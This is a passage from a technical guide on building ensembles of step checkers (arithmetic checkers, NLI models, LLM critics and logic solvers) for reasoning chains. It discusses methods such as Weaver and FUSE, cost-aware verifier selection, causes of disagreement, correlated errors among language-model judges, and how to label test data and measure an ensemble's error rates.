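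0.00841 × 0.00912 / 0.00448 = 0.0171 = *p*(1 − *p*) × *d*<sub>critic</sub>²

If *p* is 5%, *d* for the critic is 0.60. The critic flags 8% of all steps, which must equal its false-alarm rate plus 0.05 × 0.60. Its false-alarm rate is therefore 5% and its catch rate 65%, the same rates the example started with.

The method needs most of the checkers to be better than chance, because three checkers that were always wrong would agree just as well. It also needs a lot of data when errors are rare. The arithmetic checker and the NLI model both flag only about 6 of the 1,000 steps. If they both flagged two more, with everything else unchanged, the critic's estimated catch rate would be 55%, and with two fewer it would be 85%.

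### Weaver

*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to language models. Its system, Weaver, chooses among many complete answers to the same question rather than judging individual steps.

Weaver combined scores from up to 33 verifiers to choose among 100 answers that Llama 3.3 70B wrote to each question. Some verifiers were language models prompted to say whether an answer was right, and others were reward models, which give a numerical score. Weaver puts the scores on a common scale, turns each into a yes or a no, and discards verifiers that nearly always give the same verdict. It then estimates each verifier's accuracy by finding the values that best reproduce the agreement between every pair of verifiers, and applies Bayes' rule to find the answer most likely to be right. It needs labels for about 1%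 of the questions to estimate the share of right answers and set the cutoffs between yes and no.

Weaver chose a right answer from 100 answers to each question for 87.7% of the questions, averaged over four benchmarks of mathematics and general knowledge. A majority vote among the 100 answers was right for 72.2%, and choosing by an unweighted average of ten highly rated reward models was right for 69.1%. At least one of the 100 answers was right for 91.9% of the questions, so no method of choosing among them could have scored higher.

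How the scores were prepared mattered about as much as how they were weighted. Weaver averaged 79.0% with a fixed cutoff of 0.5 between yes and no, and up to 87.5% when labelled examples were used to set the cutoff. In a separate comparison, dropping verifiers that nearly always returned yes or nearly always returned no raised accuracy from 79.4% to 85.2%. Running so many verifiers takes a lot of computation, so Saad-Falcon and colleagues also trained a 400-million-parameter model to imitate the combined verdict. It kept about 98% of the accuracy.

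### FUSE and the case for plain averages

In *FUSE*, Lee, Ma and colleagues (2026) removed the remaining labels, reran Weaver on its own data, and compared both systems with a plain average of all the available verifiers. The figures are percentages of questions for which each method chose a right answer.

| Method | GPQA Diamond | MATH500 | MMLU | MMLU Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | IMO Shortlist |
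|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random answer | 42.3 | 78.0 | 82.6 | 69.9 | 52.1 | 53.3 |
| Plain average | 57.6 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 87.0 | 51.4 | 63.8 |
| Weaver | 64.1 | 93.4 | 94.9 | 90.2 | 51.2 | 62.1 |
| FUSE | 64.4 | 92.8 | 94.1 | 91.4 | 54.3 | 63.8 |

On the first four benchmarks, the ones Weaver was built for, the plain average of all the verifiers reaches about 82% and Weaver about 86%. Estimating the weights therefore adds about 3 points, far less than the 19-point gain measured against the original baseline of ten reward models. The rerun also gives Weaver 64.1% on GPQA Diamond, where the original paper reports 72.1%. Lee and colleagues found several typing errors in the original tables while running Weaver's published code.

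FUSE was developed because the independence assumption fails for language models. An older method estimates the verifiers' accuracies from their agreement, then weights them as if they were independent. It did worse than the plain average in 7 of 10 settings. Lee and colleagues therefore look for cutoffs that make the verifiers behave as independently as possible. They can test for independence without labels. If the verifiers are independent, the three-way agreement of *i*, *j* and *k*, divided by the agreement of *i* and *j*, depends only on *k*. Large differences in this ratio between pairs *i* and *j*, for the same *k*, show that some verifiers depend on one another.

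Once FUSE has chosen the cutoffs, it estimates each verifier's accuracy from pairs and triples of verifiers. It also estimates the share of answers that are right, which Weaver needs labels to estimate. For each answer, FUSE calculates the chance that it is right from every possible group of three verifiers and averages the results. It then fits its final weights using these averages as provisional labels.

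The test of independence needs at least four checkers. Three checkers that flag or pass each step yield seven independent frequencies, and the model has seven unknowns (three catch rates, three false-alarm rates and the share of wrong steps), so none of the frequencies is left over to test independence. In the invented case, the arithmetic checker, NLI model and critic could therefore produce exact-looking estimates even if they shared most of their errors, so a builder with only three checkers will need labels.

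The last two columns of the table show when weighting the verifiers helps. On the IMO Shortlist problems, the nine verifiers were about equally good and nearly independent, and no method beat the plain average. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, the plain average and Weaver both did slightly worse than choosing an answer at random. FUSE did better than random by 2.2 points, or about 14 of the 649 questions. The best single verifier, GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort, scored 53.5%, less than a point below FUSE's combination of seven verifiers.

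### Paying for fewer checks

Applying these rules by running every checker on every step is often wasteful, because some verdicts can't change the outcome. Under the rule "arithmetic checker, or the other two together", the critic matters only if the NLI model has flagged the step and the arithmetic checker hasn't. In the invented case, that happens on about 90 of the 1,000 steps. Running the other two checkers first, and the critic only on those steps, would save more than 900 critic calls and give identical verdicts. The two-of-three rule needs the critic only when the first two disagree, which is on about 103 steps. The "arithmetic checker or critic" rule catches more errors but needs the critic on about 980 steps.

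*Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (Hajihashemi and Shen, 2026) describes a program that learns which verifier to run. Answers arrive one at a time, and the program picks one verifier for each. It combines the verifier's score with the share of other answers to the same question that agree with this one. The program accepts the answer if the result is high and rejects it if the result is low. For results in between, it consults an "oracle", an expensive judge whose verdict is treated as correct.

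The program rates each verifier *k* by a loss that weighs its errors against its cost:

loss = λ(*s<sub>k</sub>* − *g*)² + (1 − λ)*c<sub>k</sub>*

Here *s<sub>k</sub>* is the combined score, *g* is the oracle's verdict (1 for right, 0 for wrong), *c<sub>k</sub>* is the verifier's cost and λ sets how much accuracy matters. The program picks verifiers with lower losses more often. It also occasionally consults the oracle on answers it would have accepted or rejected anyway, because otherwise it could not detect the wrong answers it was accepting. It uses these verdicts to adjust each verifier's two cutoffs so that neither error rate exceeds a chosen limit.

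The experiment had two small verifiers, Qwen2-1.5B at a cost of 0.10 and Qwen2.5-3B at 0.20, with the oracle at 1.0. The results on 400 problems from MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics, were:

| Method | Problems solved | Average cost | Wrong answers accepted | Oracle consulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B only | 67.8% | 0.371 | 76.6% | 27.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B only | 69.8% | 0.343 | 58.5% | 14.3% |
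| Learned choice | 73.3% | 0.308 | 16.5% | 19.5% |

The learned choice was also the most accurate and used the fewest resources on the three other datasets. It is unclear how much of this comes from choosing between verifiers, because Hajihashemi and Shen attribute the gains to the combination of the choice, the adjusted scores and the use of the oracle.

The cost figure is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. Subtracting the oracle's share leaves 0.113 per answer for the verifier, which means the program picked the cheap verifier about 87% of the time. But the paper reports that on MATH the probability of picking it was 55% for easy problems and 19% for hard ones. At those rates the total would be at least 0.34, about the same as for Qwen2.5-3B alone. The two sets of figures may come from different runs. The discrepancy affects the reported saving but not the gain in accuracy.

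The approach also needs an oracle, which the program used for 15% to 25% of the answers on the four datasets. For MATH, the oracle was another language model, GPT-4o. For steps in ordinary prose, the nearest equivalent would be a person or a much stronger critic.

### From whole answers to single steps

Weaver, FUSE and the learned choice of verifiers all judge whole answers, and none of the three papers tests its method on separate steps. Weaver and FUSE also only rank answers to the same question. A builder would have to change several things to use these methods in a critic ensemble.

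Flagging wrong steps requires more accurate scores than ranking answers does. A verifier that scores every answer 0.2 too high still ranks them correctly, but a step checker with the same fault would pass many wrong steps. A step ensemble needs probabilities it can compare with a fixed cutoff, and checking whether steps given a 70% chance of being wrong are wrong 70% of the time requires labelled steps.

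The meaning of a label also changes. A final answer is either right or wrong, but whether a step after an error counts as right depends on the labelling policy. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) labels only the position of the first wrong step, because correctness may be ambiguous after it. All the checkers have to follow the same policy, or differences in policy will show up in the estimates as differences in accuracy. Steps that repeat the same wrong number also shouldn't count as separate errors.

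FUSE can estimate how good each verifier is on a single question, because it has 50 or 100 answers to compare. A step occurs once, in one chain, so a checker's accuracy on steps has to be estimated from many chains. That accuracy depends heavily on the kind of step, so there is reason to estimate it separately for calculations, facts and inferences. But dividing the steps leaves less data for each estimate. When Saad-Falcon and colleagues divided questions into five groups by difficulty, Weaver's average with the 70B model fell from 85.8% to 79.3%.

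Missing verdicts also need different treatment. Lee and colleagues recorded a missing score as zero, the score for an entirely wrong answer. That did limited harm when 4% to 9% of the scores were missing. But an arithmetic checker abstains on every step without a calculation, so the same convention would flag all of those steps as wrong.

Weaver's rule for discarding verifiers would also cause problems. If between 20% and 80% of the answers are right, it drops any verifier that approves fewer than 20% or more than 80% of them. On a hard set where 30% of the steps are wrong, the arithmetic checker from the invented case would pass 91% of steps and be discarded, although 96% of its flags would be right. For a checker that rarely flags steps, the precision of its flags is a better test than their frequency.

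Some work combines verdicts on single steps, mainly to produce training labels for process reward models. *ScalePRM* (2025) has a model check the same solution several times and aggregates its verdicts on each step, without using an answer key. *DC-W2S* (2026), which deals with reasoning in biology, collects labels from several weak judges. It treats a label as more reliable if the judges agree on the step and judge similar steps consistently.

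When errors are rare, selecting steps by agreement yields few examples of wrong steps. In the invented case, the three checkers agree on about 837 of the 1,000 steps and flag only 4 of those. The resulting labels would be about 99% accurate, but only 4 wrong steps would be labeled wrong, and another 7 would be labeled correct. A model trained on these labels could do well by passing every step.

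## Disagreement and shared errors among the checkers

In the invented case, the three checkers disagree on about 163 of the 1,000 steps. A combination rule turns each disagreement into a verdict, but repairing the argument or improving the ensemble also requires knowing why the checkers disagreed. One checker may have returned no verdict, or two may both be right because they answered different questions. A disagreement shows that a checker made a mistake only if two checkers judged the same question differently.

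### Missing verdicts

*Viva La Vida* (Xu, Zheng and Han, 2026) describes a system that searched for a proof of an open problem in coding theory. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed each finished attempt, and the system accepted a proof only if all three approved it. It recorded a failed call or an unreadable reply as "not approved".

Twelve attempts reached the reviewers, and the system rejected all of them. The records looked exactly like unanimous rejections, but 10 of the 36 reviews contained no judgement. Eight were replies from Claude that the program couldn't read, and two were failed calls to Claude. Each was for a different attempt, so the system would have rejected those ten attempts however good their proofs were.

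Counting a failed call as approval would have been worse, since it could let an unchecked proof through. It is better to store abstentions separately and alert the operator when one could have changed the outcome.

### The arithmetic checker flags and the critic passes

If a solution contains the line "37 × 43 = 1,581", the arithmetic checker is right to reject it because the product is 1,591, but a critic evaluating the argument could easily miss the error. The critic is right to accept "$40 − 5% = $38", which the checker rejects because it has misinterpreted the percentage.

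To tell these cases apart, the arithmetic checker should log the expression it evaluated next to the original line. If the expression matches the line, the checker's result should normally stand. If it doesn't, the flag should be changed to an abstention. A critic can compare the two, but its prompt should ask whether the expression matches the line, not whether the arithmetic is right.

Sometimes the code parses the line correctly but lacks an assumption from elsewhere in the problem, such as that *x* is positive. Elimelech and colleagues suggest training future models to state such assumptions explicitly. Until models do this, the critic needs the step's premises as well as the expression.

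Code and language models can disagree often when they mark final answers. *General-Reasoner* (2025) reports that a rule-based program accepted only 22.2% of a sample of 50,000 answers that Gemini 2.0 Flash had judged correct. The program did worst on lists and free text. *From Accuracy to Robustness* therefore has a language model review only the answers that the program rejects. One 7-billion-parameter model recovered 59% of the right answers among those rejections, and 79% of the answers it accepted were right. An ensemble could likewise have a critic review the steps that the arithmetic checker flags, but a weak critic will also clear some real errors.

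### The critic flags and the arithmetic checker passes

A car travels 60 km at 30 km/h and returns at 60 km/h. The solver gives its average speed as (30 + 60) / 2 = 45 km/h. The arithmetic is correct, but the average speed is 40 km/h, because the car covers 120 km in three hours. The arithmetic checker passes the calculation and the critic flags the method, both correctly.

The ensemble should flag this step despite the arithmetic pass, which would count against the critic's objection only if that objection were to the calculation (30 + 60) / 2 = 45. A critic should therefore label each objection with its type, so that the program combining the verdicts can tell whether another checker has checked the same thing.

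Checkers can also use the same label for different things. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, had people judge whether 900 short answers were factually correct. They then tested an NLI model that flagged an answer unless a brief reference answer entailed it. Of the model's 474 errors, 468 were false alarms, which made up about 94% of the correct answers. Many of these answers presumably contained true details that the reference didn't mention.

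When asked whether the reference supported each answer, GPT-5.4 did much the same, flagging 381 of the 499 correct answers. When asked instead whether each answer was factually correct, with a prompt that distinguished missing information from contradictions, it flagged only 76. Its misses rose from 4 to 47, but its total errors fell by about two thirds. Changing the question reduced errors more here than a better way of combining the verdicts could have.

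### The NLI model reports a contradiction and the solver finds none

In the concert-ticket solution, one step gives the discount as $2 per ticket and the next gives it as $0.02. Suppose the language model that translates the steps names the first quantity *discount_per_ticket* and the second *ticket_discount*. The logic solver then treats them as unrelated and finds no conflict, although the NLI model has correctly reported one. If the steps instead gave the bill as $480 before the discount and $476 after it, the solver would be right to treat the amounts as separate quantities, and the NLI model would be wrong to report a contradiction.

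In both examples, the disagreement is about whether two phrases refer to the same thing. A builder can isolate that question by adding a formula that makes the two quantities equal and running the solver again. If the solver then finds a contradiction, a critic or a person only has to decide whether the quantities really are the same. If it finds none, the NLI model may have reacted to the wording, or the translation may have lost something else. A translation that fails to run is an abstention and isn't evidence against the NLI model's answer.

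Language models are biased when judging whether sentences contradict each other. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models classified 1,000 pairs of sentences, and all nine were wrong on 51 pairs. About half of the mistakes on those pairs were false reports of a contradiction, although contradictions made up only 16.5% of the correct labels.

### Two critics disagree

Suppose a proof covers every positive whole number but omits zero, where the claim is obviously true. One critic fills in the missing case and passes the proof, and another rejects it as incomplete. The right verdict depends on how strict the ensemble is meant to be.

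Critics often interpret an unclear standard differently. In the test by Valjakka and colleagues, when asked about support from the reference, Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 84 correct answers and GPT-5.4 flagged 381. When asked about factual correctness, they flagged 54 and 76. The clearer prompt removed most of the difference.

A model's strictness can also change with the task. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), GPT-5.4 was strict about coding agents' work, while Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were more permissive. On research tasks, GPT-5.4 and Gemini often accepted partial reasoning, and Claude was strict about facts and formatting. A builder therefore can't use the same correction for a model's strictness on every task.

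Other disagreements are real conflicts, and the stronger critic is usually more reliable, as GPT-5.4 was in *Not All Proofs Are Equal*. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, Gemini approved three proofs claiming to solve the open problem, and GPT-5.4 rejected all three. No expert checked these proofs, but a system that relied on Gemini alone would have announced a solution three times. Xu and colleagues credit the use of different models but acknowledge that a second review by the same model might also have helped.

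When two critics disagree, comparing their objections is more useful than adding a third vote. The critic that passed the step can be asked to answer the specific objection, code can test a disputed calculation, and a solver can sometimes test a disputed inference. Users of Verity's disputes table have to do this work themselves.

### FregeLogic: a solver as tiebreaker

In *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11*, Akinfaderin and Diallo (2026) tested whether a solver can settle disagreements between language models. They used 960 syllogisms (arguments with two premises and a conclusion), half of which were valid. Language models tend to accept an invalid syllogism if its conclusion is believable.

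FregeLogic uses five classifiers, each pairing one of three models (Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-32B) with a prompt. If at least four agree, their verdict stands. If they split 3–2, a language model extracts the form of each statement, such as "all S are P", and the solver Z3 decides whether the conclusion follows. If the premises contradict each other, Z3 abstains and the majority verdict stands.

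| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Majority of the five classifiers | 93.4% |
| Z3 decides 3–2 splits | 94.3% |
| Z3 decides 3–2 and 4–1 splits | 91.7% |
| Z3 alone | 74.7% |

The classifiers split 3–2 on 76 syllogisms. Z3 overruled the majority on 30 of them and was right 19 times, for a net gain of 8 correct verdicts. This is weak evidence that the tiebreak helps, because 30 coin flips would split at least as unevenly as 19 to 11 about one time in five, and the researchers chose the tiebreak rule on the same dataset. The influence of believability on the verdicts fell by 16%, but it varied much more than that between parts of the data.

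In all 11 wrong overrides, Z3 rejected a valid syllogism because the language model had extracted the wrong structure. In one case, the model seems to have turned a statement that no humans are *not* made of glass into one that no humans are made of glass. An extraction error easily makes a valid argument invalid but seldom does the reverse.

The accuracy figures for valid and invalid syllogisms imply that Z3 changed the majority's verdict to "valid" about 5 times and was right each time, but changed it to "invalid" about 25 times and was right in only 14. A solver's proof that a step follows therefore seems more reliable than its failure to find one. A cautious builder could let a proof settle a split vote, and have someone check the translation when the solver finds no proof.

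### When agreement misleads

FregeLogic can't correct a mistake that all five classifiers make, because it consults Z3 only when they disagree. Any ensemble that runs extra checks only on disagreements has this weakness.

In the invented case, the NLI model raises a false alarm on 8% of correct steps and the critic on 5%. If their errors were independent, both would flag 0.4% of correct steps, or about 4 of 950. But if they share some errors, for instance because both object to an unusual but correct phrasing, they might both flag 2%, or 19 steps. That is five times as many, even though each checker's own false-alarm rate is unchanged.

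If the rule is to flag a step when either the arithmetic checker flags it or the other two both do, false alarms then rise from about 9 to 24, and precision falls from 74% to about 50%. When only the NLI model and the critic flag a step, the chance that it is wrong falls from 71% to about 33%. A program that applied Bayes' rule and assumed the checkers' errors were independent would still output 71%.

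Combining checkers also catches fewer errors when they miss the same ones. With independent checkers, the "any alarm" rule misses about 7 of the 50 wrong steps. If the NLI model misses every error that the critic misses, the rule misses about 12, because the NLI model adds false alarms but catches nothing that the critic doesn't.

### Measuring shared errors

To measure shared false alarms, a builder needs a table of both checkers' verdicts on steps that people have labelled correct. In the invented case with shared false alarms, the table is:

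| | Critic flags | Critic passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLI model flags | 19 | 57 | 76 |
| NLI model passes | 28.5 | 845.5 | 874 |
| Total | 47.5 | 902.5 | 950 |

The simplest measure divides the observed rate of joint false alarms by the rate expected under independence. Here that is 2% / 0.4%, so the checkers raise false alarms together five times as often as chance would produce. A common alternative is the phi coefficient, the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables:

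φ = (*p*<sub>both</sub> − *p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub>) / √(*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>))

Here *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are the two false-alarm rates and *p*<sub>both</sub> is the joint rate. The result is (0.02 − 0.004) / √(0.08 × 0.92 × 0.05 × 0.95) = 0.27. A value of zero would mean the false alarms are unrelated.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar measure called error consistency. It takes the share of cases in which two checkers are both right or both wrong, subtracts the share expected by chance, and divides the difference by its largest possible value. In this example, error consistency is (0.91 − 0.878) / (1 − 0.878) = 0.26.

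A builder should tabulate wrong steps separately and calculate the correlation between the checkers' misses on them, because mixing in correct steps can create a correlation even when the checkers' mistakes are independent within each group. In the original invented example, mixing them would give a φ of about 0.10 only because both checkers make more mistakes on wrong steps.

For a panel of *k* judges with an average correlation of φ̄, statisticians often calculate an effective number of judges:

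effective number = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ̄)

Two checkers with a correlation of 0.27 count as about 1.6 independent ones by this measure. The measure describes how much independent information the panel contains, but it can't be used to predict how accurate a majority vote will be.

### How often language models make the same mistakes

Work done separately can still contain the same mistakes, as a software experiment showed long before language models. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) recounts the 1986 experiment, in which Knight and Leveson found that independently written versions of a program failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem with programs written by language models in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated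 Code*. Majority votes among three or five versions achieved only 43% or 44% of the reliability gain that independent failures would have allowed. When one model wrote all the versions, the figure was below 30%.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two of the 71 models on the HELM leaderboard both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The rate would have been 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, the rate was 42%, against 13% at random.

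Other studies measured models as judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two responses. The first row below comes from Kohli, and the others from 400 pairs of responses in Hossain et al.

| Judges | Average error correlation | Effective number | Majority vote right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine models from seven families | 0.39 | 2.2 | 72.0% |
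| Five small open models | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six frontier and five small open models | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

Kohli's nine judges together did no better than the best one alone, apart from a difference of 0.2 points on one of the three datasets. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. Asking the judges to write out their reasoning first slightly raised the correlation between their errors, to 0.46.

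Some of Kohli's sentence pairs are ambiguous, and the correct label was whatever most of 100 annotators chose, so several models may have shared a reasonable minority reading rather than a mistake. But even on the pairs where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones. The models in this study are also fairly old. The three newer models in the fourth row of the table were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be.

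### Do different model families help?

Choosing critics from different companies helps little. In Kohli's panel, the average correlation was about 0.44 between models from the same family and 0.39 between models from different families. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.42 between frontier models from different companies and 0.40 between Gemini models.

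Whether two language models make the same errors seems to depend more on their accuracy than on whether they come from the same company. On Helm, Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same company gave the same wrong answer 2.2 percentage points more often, after accounting for accuracy. Raising either model's accuracy by one standard deviation added about 5.5 points. Strong models may make fewer errors that are unique to them, so a larger share of their remaining errors are ones that other strong models also make.

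Mixing strong and weak models reduces the correlation. Hossain and colleagues found an average of only 0.07 between frontier models and small open ones. The correlation is low partly because φ can't reach 1 when two models have very different error rates. At the average error rates in this experiment, it could reach only about 0.5 even if the weak model made every mistake that the strong one made. The mixed panel had the largest effective number of judges in the table, but its majority vote was less accurate than that of the three frontier models. On another dataset, about response safety, the mixed panel was more accurate, at 71.3% to 68.0%.

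The critic may also share errors with the solver. In experiments by Goel and colleagues, all nine judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, to be correct, compared with 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions, at 51% to 41%. This is a reason to choose a critic from a different family than the solver's, as Enforce recommends, but builders should still measure how often the two share errors.

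### Do different kinds of checkers help?

Nobody seems to have published data on how often an NLI model, a logic solver and a critic make the same mistakes on the same steps, so Enforce's argument for combining them remains untested.

*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) comes fairly close to comparing different kinds of checkers. Its "decision models" choose from fixed labels and give each a probability, without writing an explanation, but at least one of them, GPT-6 Luna, is also a language model. On contradictions within documents and reasoning chains, the best decision model had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on flawed and sound texts) of 73.3%, compared with 77.1% for the generative model GPT-6 Sol. Consulting other decision models when the best one was unsure didn't help with contradictions, but it added 2 to 3 points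 on factual errors and on claims that conflicted with a source. The researchers suggest that overlapping errors explain the difference.

The same model can also check proofs in different ways. Saldivar and Slivinski (2026), in *Theoria*, gave GPT-5.5 95 proofs with one planted error each. It missed 16 errors when it judged whole proofs and 5 when it judged explicit changes from one step to the next. Most of the gain came from detecting unstated premises. But the whole-proof check also missed 4 of the 5 errors that the step-by-step check missed. If the misses were independent, we would expect fewer than one such overlap. Running both checks would therefore have caught only one more error than the step-by-step check alone.

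The overlap was smaller on natural errors. A solver answered 30 of 185 expert-level questions incorrectly. Theoria's step-by-step system and a Claude Opus critic that judged whole solutions each accepted 8 of the wrong answers. They had 2 in common, about as many as expected if their errors were independent (8 × 8 / 30 = 2.1). A critic based on GPT-5.5 accepted 7 wrong answers and shared 4 with each of the others, about twice as many as expected. All three systems agreed in accepting 67 answers, 2 of which were wrong. These numbers are too small to show which differences between checkers matter most.

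Checkers can also fail together because they receive the same faulty input, such as a step that the splitting program has altered. If one language model both criticises the steps and translates them for the logic solver, a single misreading can affect both verdicts. FregeLogic has this weakness, since Llama 4 Maverick extracted nearly all the structures for Z3 and was also among the models available as classifiers. Using another model for the translation would remove the dependence on a single model, though the two models might still misread the same sentence.

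## Measuring the error rates of the whole ensemble

The ensemble's error rate can be calculated from the checkers' individual error rates only if the checkers make mistakes independently, and evidence from language models suggests that they often don't. A builder therefore has to run the whole ensemble on labelled steps and count its errors.

### Which chains to test on

The test chains should come from the model that the ensemble will check, answering the kind of question its users ask. Public test sets are useful for a first comparison of critics, but they become outdated quickly. They aren't limited to mathematics, and *Reasoning Jury* reports that the 1,236 records in DeltaBench also cover coding and general reasoning. The solutions in ProcessBench come from models that don't reason at length before answering, and *OPV* reports that most long-reasoning critics now reach an F1 above 90%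 when judging whether such a solution contains an error. Newer solvers make subtler mistakes, so a critic that does well on ProcessBench may be much worse at catching those.

If the ensemble's flags go back to the solver, they change what the solver writes next. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026) construct a harmful case in *Verify to Amplify*, a theoretical paper on checkers that learn from feedback. In it, one false alarm pushes the solver onto a different route, which contains a wrong step that almost never occurs in the chains collected beforehand. Real solvers may behave better, but the builder should collect at least some of the test chains with the ensemble switched on.

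The builder then divides the chains into a tuning set and a test set, putting all chains that answer the same question in the same set because they tend to contain the same mistakes. The builder uses the tuning set to choose the prompts, cutoffs and combination rule, and doesn't use the test set until those choices are final.

### Labels that people disagree about

REVEAL shows how hard labelling is even with a careful procedure. Jacovi and colleagues split the labelling into two tasks. In one, annotators judged the logic of each step, assuming every stated fact was true. In the other, they checked the facts against Wikipedia. A chain that gives Texas 39.53 million people and California 39.24 million, and concludes that Texas has more, is logically correct, although the figure for Texas is wrong. Five annotators labelled each answer in each task and wrote a reason for every label.

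The annotators still agreed only moderately. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.49 for factual steps and 0.46 for logical ones.

In the main part of the dataset, 87.5% of logical steps were labelled as correct. If each annotator's labels were split in the same proportion, an alpha of 0.46 would mean that two annotators gave the same label to roughly 88% of the steps. Most of that agreement would be on steps that both marked correct. When one annotator marked a step wrong, a second would have agreed only about 53% of the time.

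Jacovi and colleagues set aside the 18% of answers that had at least one step on which fewer than three annotators chose the same label. These answers averaged 5.1 steps, compared with 3.4 for the rest, presumably because a longer answer has more steps to disagree about. Error rates measured on the remaining answers are probably too low, since they leave out the disputed cases.

The researchers also looked for the causes of disagreement in 52 disputed logical steps. A step could have several:

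| Complication | Share of disputed logical steps |
|---|---|
| Calculation or units | 42% |
| Unclear reference | 31% |
| Invalid inference in an earlier step | 29% |
| Dispute about relevance | 23% |
| World knowledge | 15% |

Calculation is a surprising top category, since code can settle most sums. One likely reason is that a quarter of REVEAL's questions ask for estimates, such as how much water a school uses in a week. An annotator then has to decide how rough a calculation may be, which no arithmetic checker can decide. Written instructions about rounding and units would probably prevent some of these disputes. A fixed policy for steps that follow an error would resolve some of the third group. REVEAL leaves the logical label undefined for a step that follows a logically incorrect one.

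Wrong labels distort the measured miss rate most when errors are rare. If 50 of 1,000 steps are wrong and annotators mistakenly mark 1% of the correct steps as wrong, a perfect checker would pass those nine or ten steps and appear to miss about 16% of the errors.

To correct labeling mistakes, annotators should recheck every step where the ensemble disagrees with the label, plus a random sample of the steps where they agree. Rechecking only the disagreements makes the ensemble look more accurate than it is, because it corrects the labels that wrongly counted against the ensemble but misses the steps where both are wrong. The annotators shouldn't see the ensemble's verdict.

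### How many steps to label

A checker that raises 100 flags with no false alarms could still have a long-run false-flag rate of about 3%. At that rate, 100 independent flags would include no false ones about 5% of the time (0.97<sup>100</sup> = 0.048), so the result rules out only higher rates at 95% confidence. More generally, if *n* independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the true failure rate is about 3/*n*. If the 100 flags come from only 20 chains, they aren't independent, and the true rate could be higher still.

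Misses are harder to measure than false alarms because they are among the many unflagged steps. In an invented example, an ensemble judges 10,000 steps and flags 500. Annotators then label random samples of 200 flagged steps and 500 of the 9,500 unflagged steps.

They find that 120 of the 200 flagged steps are wrong, so precision is about 60% and the ensemble has caught about 300 errors. Among the 500 unflagged steps they find 5 errors, or 1%, which suggests about 95 misses in all and a miss rate of 24%. But 5 errors in 500 are compatible with a true share anywhere from 0.3% to 2.3%, or 31 to 220 misses, so the miss rate could be anywhere from 9% to 42%. Precision could be between about 53% and 67%.

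More labels would narrow the range, but labelling is slow. The mathematicians who labelled Hard2Verify needed about 16 minutes per step, and at that pace the 700 labels in this example would take almost 190 hours.

Measuring misses takes less work on chains that contain many errors, like those in Hard2Verify. A few hundred such chains give a usable miss rate, but the precision measured on them won't hold in ordinary use.

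### Removing one checker at a time

For each checker, the builder should tabulate flags, passes and abstentions separately for wrong and correct steps. The table for the whole ensemble needs its own column for steps that no checker could judge.

These figures don't show what each checker contributes. To find that out, the builder removes one checker, runs the rest on the same steps and compares the results. In the invented case of three independent checkers and 1,000 steps, the rule that flags a step on any alarm gives:

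| Ensemble | Errors caught, of 50 | False alarms, of 950 |
|---|---|---|
| All three checkers | 43 | 124 |
| Without the arithmetic checker | 40 | 120 |
| Without the NLI model | 38 | 52 |
| Without the critic | 29 | 80 |

The arithmetic checker catches 15 errors, but removing it would make the ensemble miss only 3 of them, because another checker also flags the other 12. Keeping it adds only 4 false alarms.

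Removing one checker at a time can mislead if two checkers are nearly duplicates. Removing either one changes almost nothing, so a builder might mistakenly drop both. Removing similar checkers together as well as separately is safer. The combination rule also has to be set again on the tuning set after each removal.

Small test sets make these comparisons very uncertain. If a checker alone catches 3 of 50 errors, its true contribution could be from about 1% to 17% of errors. This evidence is enough to justify keeping a checker that runs in milliseconds, but not one that needs much more compute.

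### Planted errors

Planting errors in sound chains avoids most of the labelling, because whoever plants an error knows where it is. It is also a good way to test the checking software. If someone changes one digit in a sum in each of 100 chains and the arithmetic checker flags only 60, the program that extracts the sums is probably failing on most of the other 40.

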